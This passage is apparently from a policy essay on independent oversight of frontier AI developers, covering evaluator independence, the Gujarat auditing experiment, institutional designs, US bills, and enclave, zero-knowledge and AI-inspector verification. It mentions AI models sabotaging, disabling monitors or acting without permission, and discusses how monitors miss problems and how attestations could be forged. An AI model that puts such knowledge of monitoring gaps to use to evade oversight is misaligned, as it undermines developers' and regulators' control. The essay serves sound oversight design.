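Anthropic also chose METR, but doesn't pay it. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although it accepts free computing credits. Anthropic could still end METR's access, which would hurt METR because its reputation depends on seeing what others can't.

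Some critics doubt that METR is really independent, since it has links to Anthropic's investors and staff. One of them is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI. The concern is reasonable, because a donor who owned shares in Anthropic would benefit if the company looked safe, and METR's rule, as AFP describes it, doesn't mention investors. But METR also wrote that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR protects Anthropic. Disclosing personal ties is more realistic than banning them all, because almost everyone with the necessary skills knows people at the developers, and a ban would leave hardly anyone to do the work.

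Future ties can also matter. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an evaluator whose owners hoped to sell to a developer would have an obvious reason to soften its criticism of that developer, so evaluators should disclose takeover talks too.

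Government institutes such as UK AISI depend least on developers for money, since taxpayers fund them, and no developer can fire their directors. But developers decide whether to give them unreleased models, and governments can block that access. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on sharing American models with the British institute, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. While the block was in place, British testers could not get early access to those models, even if the developers wanted to share them. The US government also has power over its own institute, CAISI, as Collin Burns's removal showed.

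### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether a client's money affects an evaluator's findings comes from pollution audits in India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised experiment there and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, required factories that could pollute badly to get an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured what came out of its chimneys and waste pipes and reported to the state's pollution board. The board certified the auditors and could take the certificate away, so in theory they had a good reason to be honest.

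The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory had no control over the money.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
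- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but re-checks put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

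Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Those who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully on the factories in the new one. The incentives were probably the cause, because these auditors had the same character and skill under both systems.

The factories also polluted less than under the old system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between factories. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the board once it had accurate reports. Gujarat later made random assignment of auditors its normal practice.

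The researchers made the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Paying auditors from a pool might achieve little if factories could still choose them.

### What carries over to AI

Even without a bribe, a Gujarat auditor who wanted to be hired again had a reason to please the factory by misreporting. An AI evaluator who wants another contract or another month of access has the same reason to please the developer.

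The remedy is harder to apply to AI models. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent teams could examine the same model and honestly disagree about whether it would sabotage its developer, and there is no limit to compare their findings with. Re-checks would work much better for claims about a company's controls, such as how many people can copy the model's weights.

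Random assignment also works only if auditors are roughly interchangeable. In AI, a random draw could send biologists to examine a model's hacking ability. Because there are so few evaluators, it would also move the same people between rival developers, which is what the companies fear.

Bias would probably look different too. Many Gujarat auditors seem to have made up numbers, whereas an AI evaluator is more likely to choose a lenient test or soften what it writes, as METR did when it left some unflattering claims out of its report on four developers. Rechecking the data wouldn't reveal that a test was lenient, but a second team that designed its own tests might.

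Still, most of the system could be adapted. A body such as CAISI could choose from a short list of qualified evaluators for each subject, a central fund could pay them, and a second team with the same access could repeat part of the work. The choice wouldn't have to be random, as long as the developer didn't make it.

### The researchers' letter

In a September 2026 letter, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, demanded that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, the letter said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and that evaluators should not have other significant business with developers or be paid based on their findings.

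These conditions are strict about business ties but weaker on pay, and they don't cover who chooses the evaluator. A developer could still pick its evaluator and pay a fixed fee. Many of the Gujarat auditors might have met the same conditions, because a fixed fee doesn't formally depend on the findings, even when everyone understands that a bad report will lose the client. The signatories may have had little choice, though, because a ban on developers' money would have been hard to demand before anyone had set up another source of funding.

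### Four ways to arrange it

Most proposals for a permanent system fall into four groups, though they can overlap. This is how each would usually answer the four questions:

| Design | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss? | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer | The developer can switch; the government can revoke a licence | Verifiers may want other work from developers |
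| Industry-funded body modelled on FINRA | The law makes one body responsible for every developer | Industry, through a levy | No single developer; the body's board can dismiss staff | Developers have seats on the board and lend staff |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer; the developer can change insurer | The insurer may sell the developer other policies |
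| Pooled or public funding | The fund or a public agency | Taxpayers, donors or a levy | The fund's trustees or the government | Donors may own shares in developers |

#### Licensed private verifiers

Under Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must pay one of them for oversight. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises the idea but summarises the case for it fairly. Supporters argue that officials understand AI systems less well than the companies do and that detailed rules go out of date, while private verifiers are closer to the technology and would compete to develop better standards. A Fortune commentary (2026) argues that guaranteed demand would also make verification a field of its own and attract engineers who now work mostly for developers.

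*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that joins gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. In return, a government-authorised private body checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. Oversight would cover the whole company, including models for internal use, because individual models change too often to be overseen one by one. Covering internal models is an advantage over laws that apply only from release. But a company that keeps its best model in-house needs no protection against customers misusing it, so the companies that most need oversight might not join.

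Several states have taken up parts of the idea. Connecticut has a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a developer in court but would not protect it completely. Virginia has asked a commission to study the model.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, so a verifier could win business by being lenient. The government could take away a lenient verifier's licence, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But the threat of losing a licence is limited protection, since Gujarat's auditors were lenient even though they had certificates to lose. The government would also have to notice the leniency, and if the worst accidents are rare, a bad verifier could have a clean record for years. Having someone other than the developer choose the verifier would help much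 more, and could be combined with licensing.

#### An industry body under federal supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who fund it and have to belong to it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can change its rules. Google proposed a similar body for AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made his own case for one in July. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC.

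The most detailed design is by Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Its main features are:

- Every company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations must join.
- Independent members outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. FINRA has 12 public members and 10 from industry.
- The body's own staff audit developers through the whole life of a model, and models for internal use must pass safety tests too.
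- Its budget comes from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which pass on the cost to everyone who uses it.
- A federal supervisor, built around CAISI, approves the rules and can write its own if the body doesn't act.

Thomas thinks such a body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would never allow for civil servants. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but couldn't remove a private board. Given CAISI's experience with directors, that protection seems a substantial advantage.

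Many people worry that industry would capture its own regulator. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the credit ratings that investment issuers paid for, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that a board's public members can drift from public priorities. They propose spending industry money on shared testing equipment and keeping it out of any decision about what "safe" means.

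Thomas replies that a levy would stop any one developer from threatening the body's budget. Thomas adds that rival developers would want strict checks on one another, and that a supervisor could step in if the body became too lenient. These arguments are persuasive about favouritism towards a single company, but less so about interests that all the developers share, such as avoiding an expensive test that would delay everyone. Some of the largest providers of computing power, including Google, also build frontier models, so the levy would make the body's funding less independent of developers than it appears.

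#### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for the damage, which gives it a more direct reason to avoid being too lenient than assessors have in any of the other designs. Insurers of steam boilers began sending out their own inspectors in the 19th century for much the same reason. If insurance were a condition of operating, insurers would also have some power to stop a developer, because one that nobody would cover could not operate.

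The weakness is that an insurer's possible loss has a limit. If an accident has a yearly probability *p* and would cause damage *L*, but the policy pays no more than *K*, the insurer's expected cost is

*p* × min(*L*, *K*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurance policy pays up to $5 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $50 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than $50 million a year on preventing the accident, even though prevention would be worth 200 times as much to society as a whole.

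Insurers also set prices from past losses, and AI has hardly any. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what caused it.

A supporter of insurance could answer that small accidents often have the same causes as large ones. An insurer that had to pay for the next break-in like the one at Hugging Face would want to know how the developer isolates its tests, and that scrutiny would help against worse accidents too. The government could also cover losses above the private limit and charge developers according to their risk. American nuclear operators already have private cover plus a shared pool that they must all pay into if one plant has a very costly accident. Insurance would then be a good addition for ordinary losses, but somebody other than the insurer would still have to judge the risk of the largest ones.

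#### Pooled or public funding

The Gujarat experiment most directly supports having a fund or agency both choose and pay the evaluator. The evaluator would then lose nothing by reporting bad news. Anthropic says it favours such funding, so at least one developer might contribute willingly.

The money could come from taxes, a levy or donations, but a government can cut a budget out of spite, developers can lobby against a levy, and large donors may have investments in AI. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year agreements that tie a developer's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. Independent trustees could then hold the money and choose the evaluators.

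Some legislators, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, would prefer the government to do the testing itself. He argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is right about clearances for nuclear or cyber work. But a security agency would be a poor judge of its own classified projects, and CAISI is short of people too. A public fund that can also hire outside evaluators therefore seems better than relying on one agency.

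Pooled funding wouldn't give evaluators access or authority by itself. They would also need a law, or a contract that the developer can't easily leave.

### Where the federal proposals stand

As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted any of these systems. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the licensed-verifier model. According to AI Frontiers, it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors also want uniform national standards, to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

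Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, hopes the House will pass it before Democrats take control on 3 January 2027. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Anthropic alone expects to put $1 billion into its partnership with Accenture, or about $200 million a year if it spreads the money evenly.

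Lori Trahan, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require more incident reporting, and it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Democrats will control the Senate as well, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

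Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a rival bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

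In July, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan modelled on FINRA. The accord that Trump and the companies signed in September took a lighter approach. It lets each company find its own outside auditor or evaluator, and NPR described it as a signal that there would be no government regulation for now.

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, developers would also typically choose and pay their verifiers, and none of the changes Lau and colleagues describe would alter that. A fairly short amendment could let CAISI assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy. Judging by the evidence from Gujarat, this might improve the audits more than having them cover more subjects.

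## Oversight delegated to software

Human inspectors can't forget what they have seen, which is a large part of why developers redact reports, escort visitors and want to stop evaluators from working for their rivals. Clean teams reduce the number of people who know a secret, but those people still remember it. A program can read the same material, give an answer and then be deleted.

### The inspection paradox

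The economist Kenneth Arrow described the underlying problem in 1962. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until she knows it, and then she has no reason to pay for it. She can't return it after inspecting it, as she could return a car after a test drive. An evaluator is in much the same position, because she has to see a developer's records to judge whether they reveal a danger, and by then she has also learned the secrets in them.

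*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), by Nasim Rahaman and colleagues, tests a way around the paradox in a simulated marketplace where AI agents shop for information on behalf of customers. The seller lets an agent read the information before buying it, because the system can make the agent forget it afterwards. Customers got better results when their agents could inspect the information first.

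The same idea could work for oversight. A software inspector could read everything relevant, release one answer that both sides had agreed to allow, and then be deleted. It could also protect the evaluator's test questions, which the developer mustn't see. Bucknall and colleagues found that current methods of outside evaluation are particularly poor at protecting evaluators' secrets.

### One inspection, step by step

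Suppose a developer has promised that a monitor reads every internal session with its newest model. An evaluator wants to check, but the session logs are full of unpublished research. The inspection could go like this:

1. The two sides agree on the program and its output. Here it is a short program that compares the list of sessions with the monitor's records. It prints "yes" if every session appears in both and "no" if one is missing, and it can't print anything else.
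2. The developer commits to its data. It puts the logs through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and gives the evaluator the string. Changing one character of the logs would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. The developer adds a long random number to the file first, so that outsiders can't guess the contents and test their guess.
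3. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. This is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. The program hashes the logs it receives and stops if the result doesn't match the developer's string.
4. The chip attests to what ran, by signing a statement with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
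5. The verdict leaves the enclave with the signed statement. The enclave then shuts down and destroys the temporary keys that encrypted its memory, so nobody can recover the logs from it.

The signed statement looks roughly like this:

signature = Sign(hash of the program, hash of the data, answer, random number)

The evaluator picks a new random number for each inspection so that the developer cannot reuse an old statement. She checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has certified. The check fails if the program, the logs or the answer has changed.

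Both sides also need proof that the right program is loaded in the enclave before they send it anything. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes this stage in a private chat system. The user's laptop sends the message only after checking proof that the remote processor and its graphics chip are genuine and in protected mode.

A hash of a program is useful only if someone knows which program it belongs to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends "reproducible builds", meaning that anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hash. A single honest person can then expose a substituted program by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash.

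### How much can an answer leak?

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 200 answers reveal at most 200 bits, however much secret material the program read. That is 25 bytes, enough to store the text "No session skipped review". METR's full report to Anthropic ran to about 100 pages, or more than a million bits of text. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it through such answers would take 80 billion inspections of 200 questions each.

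Predictable answers reveal even less. If everyone is 95% sure that the answer will be "yes", it carries on average

0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The limit has to account for everything the program outputs. If it can also report an error, each answer has three possible values and carries up to 1.58 bits, so 200 answers could reveal up to 317 bits. Response times might also reveal information, which is a reason to release every answer after the same delay.

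A few bits can still be valuable. Someone who can choose each question after seeing the last answer can find one number among 1,024 with ten yes-or-no questions, by halving the range each time. A competitor could therefore use ten answers to learn quite precisely what share of a developer's computing power goes to reinforcement learning. Agreeing on all the questions in advance and limiting their number would prevent most of this.

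### Audits in secure hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype at the University of Cambridge. They audited Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Amazon's enclaves, which they used, had no graphics chips (GPUs), so they compressed the model and ran it on ordinary processors. These are some of their results, with costs measured per 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes):

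| | Compressed model in an enclave | Compressed model on an ordinary processor | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with the GPU. Most of the gap came from the lack of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected that newer GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

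Compression is a more serious problem for safety tests. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but an auditor still has to assume that the two behave alike. The original may be able to do a dangerous task that the compressed model fails.

The prototype can also show users that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit. Regulators could adapt this check to internal use, where engineers may alter a model the day after an assessment.

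OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has taken the idea closer to real frontier models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. The software worked, but neither side had a secret to protect, because they tested GPT-2, a public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from the previous year:

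- AVERI, a nonprofit research institute, used prompts on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. They came from a reserve set belonging to the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

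The procedure also had to allow for secret code on both sides. Trask and colleagues explain that each party may hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. This only partly worked in the pilot, because Google's software depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't independently reproduce every part of the software, and the pilot relied on a Google service to sign and verify the attestation. Google thus owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. AVERI still had to trust Google, though less than if it had typed its prompts into the ordinary service.

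The technical report gives no test scores. Its figure of less than 5% computing overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from measurements of this pilot. The main expense, according to the report, was people's time spent on legal agreements and code review. The evaluation ran on one Nvidia H100 chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. The team plans to protect a whole cluster next.

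These trials tested a model's outputs. Work on examining its internal activity in an enclave is at an earlier stage. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let an auditor record and alter a model's activations, with controls on what leaves the enclave. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods, which it expects to inform voluntary standards. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that hospitals can use a similar arrangement to test medical AI on patient records without showing the records to the developer.

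### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

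Computer scientists can do something similar for calculations on secret data. The developer doesn't need a special chip, and the evaluator relies on mathematics instead of a manufacturer's honesty.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues applied the method to neural networks in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). In their system, ZkAudit, the developer first publishes hashes of its training data and finished weights, along with a proof that training on this data produced these weights. Anyone can then propose a question, written as a program. If the developer agrees to answer, it runs the program on the hidden data and publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program honestly.

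They tested small image classifiers and a film recommender. Anyone could check a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one was slow. A single training step on one image took between 47 seconds and more than five minutes, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The audits themselves cost:

- $10.59 to estimate whether the recommender was suppressing a film, to within one percentage point of its ranking;
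- $108 to check about 1,000 training images for a copyright holder's work;
- $8,456 to train the recommender twice and see how a change would have affected its recommendations.

These costs are low because the models were tiny. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic won't show even to METR.

Later systems are faster but still far from frontier scale. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) singles out Kaizen as a step beyond toy training runs. Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years. Proving that a finished model produced a particular output is easier, and a 2024 system called zkLLM did it in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) addressed proofs of training for large language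 models, but nobody appears to have proved the training of a frontier model.

For now these proofs seem best suited to narrow questions that come up occasionally. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends them for audits on demand, when the parties will trust only cryptography and want evidence they can recheck later. If the parties are willing to trust the hardware, it recommends enclaves instead.

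### An AI model as the inspector

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs protect an inspection, but somebody still has to write the overseers' question as a program. Much of what overseers want to know is in emails, incident reports and transcripts, and no short program can determine whether an engineer's message contains a serious warning.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using an AI model as the trusted third party. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions, what may go in and what may come out. The instruction might be, "Do these reports describe a model disabling a monitor? Answer yes or no." A filter would block any other output. The model must also keep nothing between inspections. As an extreme example, they imagine a chip that has been X-rayed and compared with its blueprints, is kept in a metal cage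 that blocks radio signals, and is switched off between uses. In practice they would mostly rely on enclaves.

Duddu and He built a version of this in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). They ran three public models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, in an enclave with one H100. In one experiment, the models answered questions about documents that contained secret names and other details. The researchers trained the models to resist revealing these, and a fourth model checked each answer and rewrote any that revealed a secret.

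Without these defences, hostile questions made two of the models reveal secrets every time and the third 57% of the time. With them, about 1% of answers contained a secret word for word, and up to 3% revealed one when paraphrases were included. Indirect questions succeeded slightly more often against one model, at 5%. A checked answer took 11 or 12 seconds, or about 40 if the checker had to rewrite it. By comparison, one purely cryptographic method takes about five minutes per token for a model of similar size. The defences also lowered the models' scores on general knowledge tests by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

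A 1% leak rate is much weaker protection than a one-bit answer. If an evaluator asked 200 hostile questions, she could expect about two of the answers to contain a secret. An honest evaluator would receive secrets less often, but a developer can't assume that every evaluator is honest. It will probably want fixed answers for its most valuable material.

The table compares the three methods, with an AI inspector running in an enclave:

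| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | AI inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties must trust | The chip maker and the program | The mathematics and the program | The chip maker, the program and the model's judgement |
| Suitable questions | Precise ones | Precise ones | Also loosely worded ones about text |
| What people have run | A commercial Google model on one chip | Training of models with up to about 10 million weights; single outputs of a model with 13 billion | Public models with 7 to 9 billion weights |
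| Main cost | Legal work and code review | Computing time | Checking each answer, and mistakes |

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. This would be most useful for reports like METR's in November, from which Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. A second evaluator could use an AI to check whether the removed evidence supported METR's conclusion, without seeing that evidence.

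### Monitoring software that a company runs on itself

Developers already use software to watch their own models, and they could easily publish statistics from it, such as the share of sessions that a monitor reviewed. This automated compliance monitoring differs from delegated inspection mainly in who controls it. The company chooses the program, can change it at any time, sees the results first and decides which ones to report. The report may be accurate, but outsiders have to trust the company, just as they would if an employee had counted the sessions by hand.

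Rules can make self-monitoring much more reliable. Large American power plants have used automatic instruments to measure the pollution in their chimneys since the 1990s. The owners run the instruments and send the data to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter. The agency prescribes how to test the instruments. Owners must fill any gaps in the data with estimates, which become less favourable the more often the instruments are out of action, so they gain little from letting one break.

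An AI regulator could copy this by counting any unlogged session as unmonitored. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration, and periodic deeper reviews. If the monitoring program ran in an enclave and signed its hourly counts, outsiders could tell whether the company had altered the program.

### Are the data complete and genuine?

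The hardest problem for every version of this idea is that the developer's data may be false or incomplete from the start. A hash shows only that the developer hasn't changed the data since committing to them. If a company leaves one server out of its logs, the program will correctly report that a monitor read every session on the list, even though the list is incomplete. ZkAudit has the same limitation, since it can't detect tampering with the training data that happened before the developer published the hash.

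A fixed program also can't detect problems it wasn't programmed to check for. It would have analysed the incomplete transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in as if they were complete, unless someone had designed it to look for gaps.

Two measures could make logs harder to falsify, though not impossible. A developer could commit to its logs every hour, so that it would have to falsify them before knowing what an inspector would ask. The program could also compare the logs with records that are harder to fake, such as electricity bills or invoices from a cloud provider. In a hypothetical example, a developer with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs account for only 61 million, the program can report that about 15% are missing. The chips might have been idle or under repair during those hours, but an evaluator would know to ask about them.

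Someone also has to confirm that the logs come from the real systems. Embedded evaluators could do this, because they can see how the company's servers fit together and talk to the engineers who run them. Software would then save the evaluators from reading the most sensitive material, but it wouldn't replace them.

### Who checks the inspector?

An enclave can prove that it ran the agreed program, but this doesn't show that the program is free of mistakes. Outside reviews of similar commercial systems suggest that mistakes are common. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in the enclaves that WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute but did not examine the underlying confidential-computing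 platform. Even a careful review can therefore miss faults in the layers it doesn't cover.

The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 academic researchers reported that they had extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors, with physical access to the machine and equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with one of these keys could forge an attestation. Attacks that need physical access are a particular problem for AI oversight, because the developer often owns the building where the machine stands. Shumailov and colleagues also point out that the H100 doesn't protect data in its own memory the way a processor's enclave does.

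Putting the machine in a neutral data centre would help, because neither side could open it there unobserved. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that one broken design can't falsify the result unnoticed. But the secret data then sit in several enclaves, and a flaw in any of them could expose the data, so this method suits a session log better than a model's weights.

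Reviewing a new program for every inspection would also be expensive. A public body such as CAISI could instead maintain a small library of approved programs for common questions. Specialists would review each program once, and all developers would use the same ones. This would also make it harder for a developer to negotiate a weaker program.

### Can anyone program "Is this safe?"

Software cannot determine whether a company's AI research is safe, at least not in a way that both the company and its overseers could check. A program would need a definition of "safe" precise enough to calculate, and nobody has one. Overseers can write programs to answer narrower questions about the company's controls, such as whether the monitor missed a session or how many accounts can copy the weights.

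An AI inspector can answer a vague question, but the answer may not mean much. Shumailov and colleagues say that their method can never offer the guarantees of cryptography, partly because ordinary language often doesn't specify exactly what to calculate. Limiting the answer to yes or no makes this worse. If a human evaluator concludes that a model is unsafe, the developer can ask for her reasons and dispute them. If software answers only "no" and then erases itself, its reasons aren't available for the developer to dispute or the public to learn from.

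A precise question can also leave out what matters. A program checking the claim about research speed in the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would have printed "yes", although METR found the claim too reassuring. An AI inspector might have noticed this if asked whether the public version gave a fair impression, but two competent readers could disagree on the answer to that kind of question.

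Inspectors also need information that isn't in the records they inspect. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) argues that an AI agent in Rahaman's marketplace may misjudge a document because it lacks other information that its customer has. An evaluator who has worked at several developers might recognise an odd training result that would look normal to a model reading one company's records. The parties could give the AI inspector more background, or let it request more documents, but they would also have to agree on each addition.

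One answer is to use software to decide where people should look. An AI inspector could read a million transcripts and release only a count of those that seem to involve a model acting without permission. The evaluators would learn a little if the count were zero, but if it were 40, they would have a strong reason to ask to read those transcripts themselves, and the agreement could oblige the developer to let them. The contract could also settle some consequences in advance, for example by requiring that money held in escrow be returned only after the enclave signs a "yes" to a precise question.

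### When one AI judges another

An AI inspector may make the same mistakes as the system it examines. Most large models learn from similar text, and some learn from one another's outputs. If the developer's monitor doesn't detect a kind of sabotage, an inspector built on a similar model may miss it too.

Suppose a monitor and an inspector each miss 10% of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 1% of serious problems. But if the inspector misses 60% of the problems that the monitor misses, they both miss 6%. The inspector then catches far fewer of the monitor's misses than it seems, and nobody can calculate how many fewer without knowing about the problems that both missed.

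Duddu and He took care to choose a checking model, Qwen3-8B, from a different company and model family than the three models it supervised. But they also used it to count the paraphrased leaks that remained. If Qwen3-8B fails to recognise some kinds of paraphrase, it would have both let them through and left them out of the count, so the true rate may be higher than 3%. The figure for exact words doesn't have this problem, because it came from a simple text search.

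Using inspectors from several model families is a sensible precaution, but only a few companies make the most capable models, and a developer is unlikely to want a rival's private model reading its records, even in an enclave. Shumailov and colleagues add that, in practice, full attestation requires open models and open-source software. The inspector could therefore be weaker than the model it has to judge.

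Evaluators can also measure how often a software inspector misses problems by planting records of known problems among the real ones. If the inspector finds all 300 planted cases, they can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. They learn little from this about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to plant. A person still has to look for those by reading a random sample of the records that the inspector passed, on the developer's premises if necessary, and will remember any confidential information in them.
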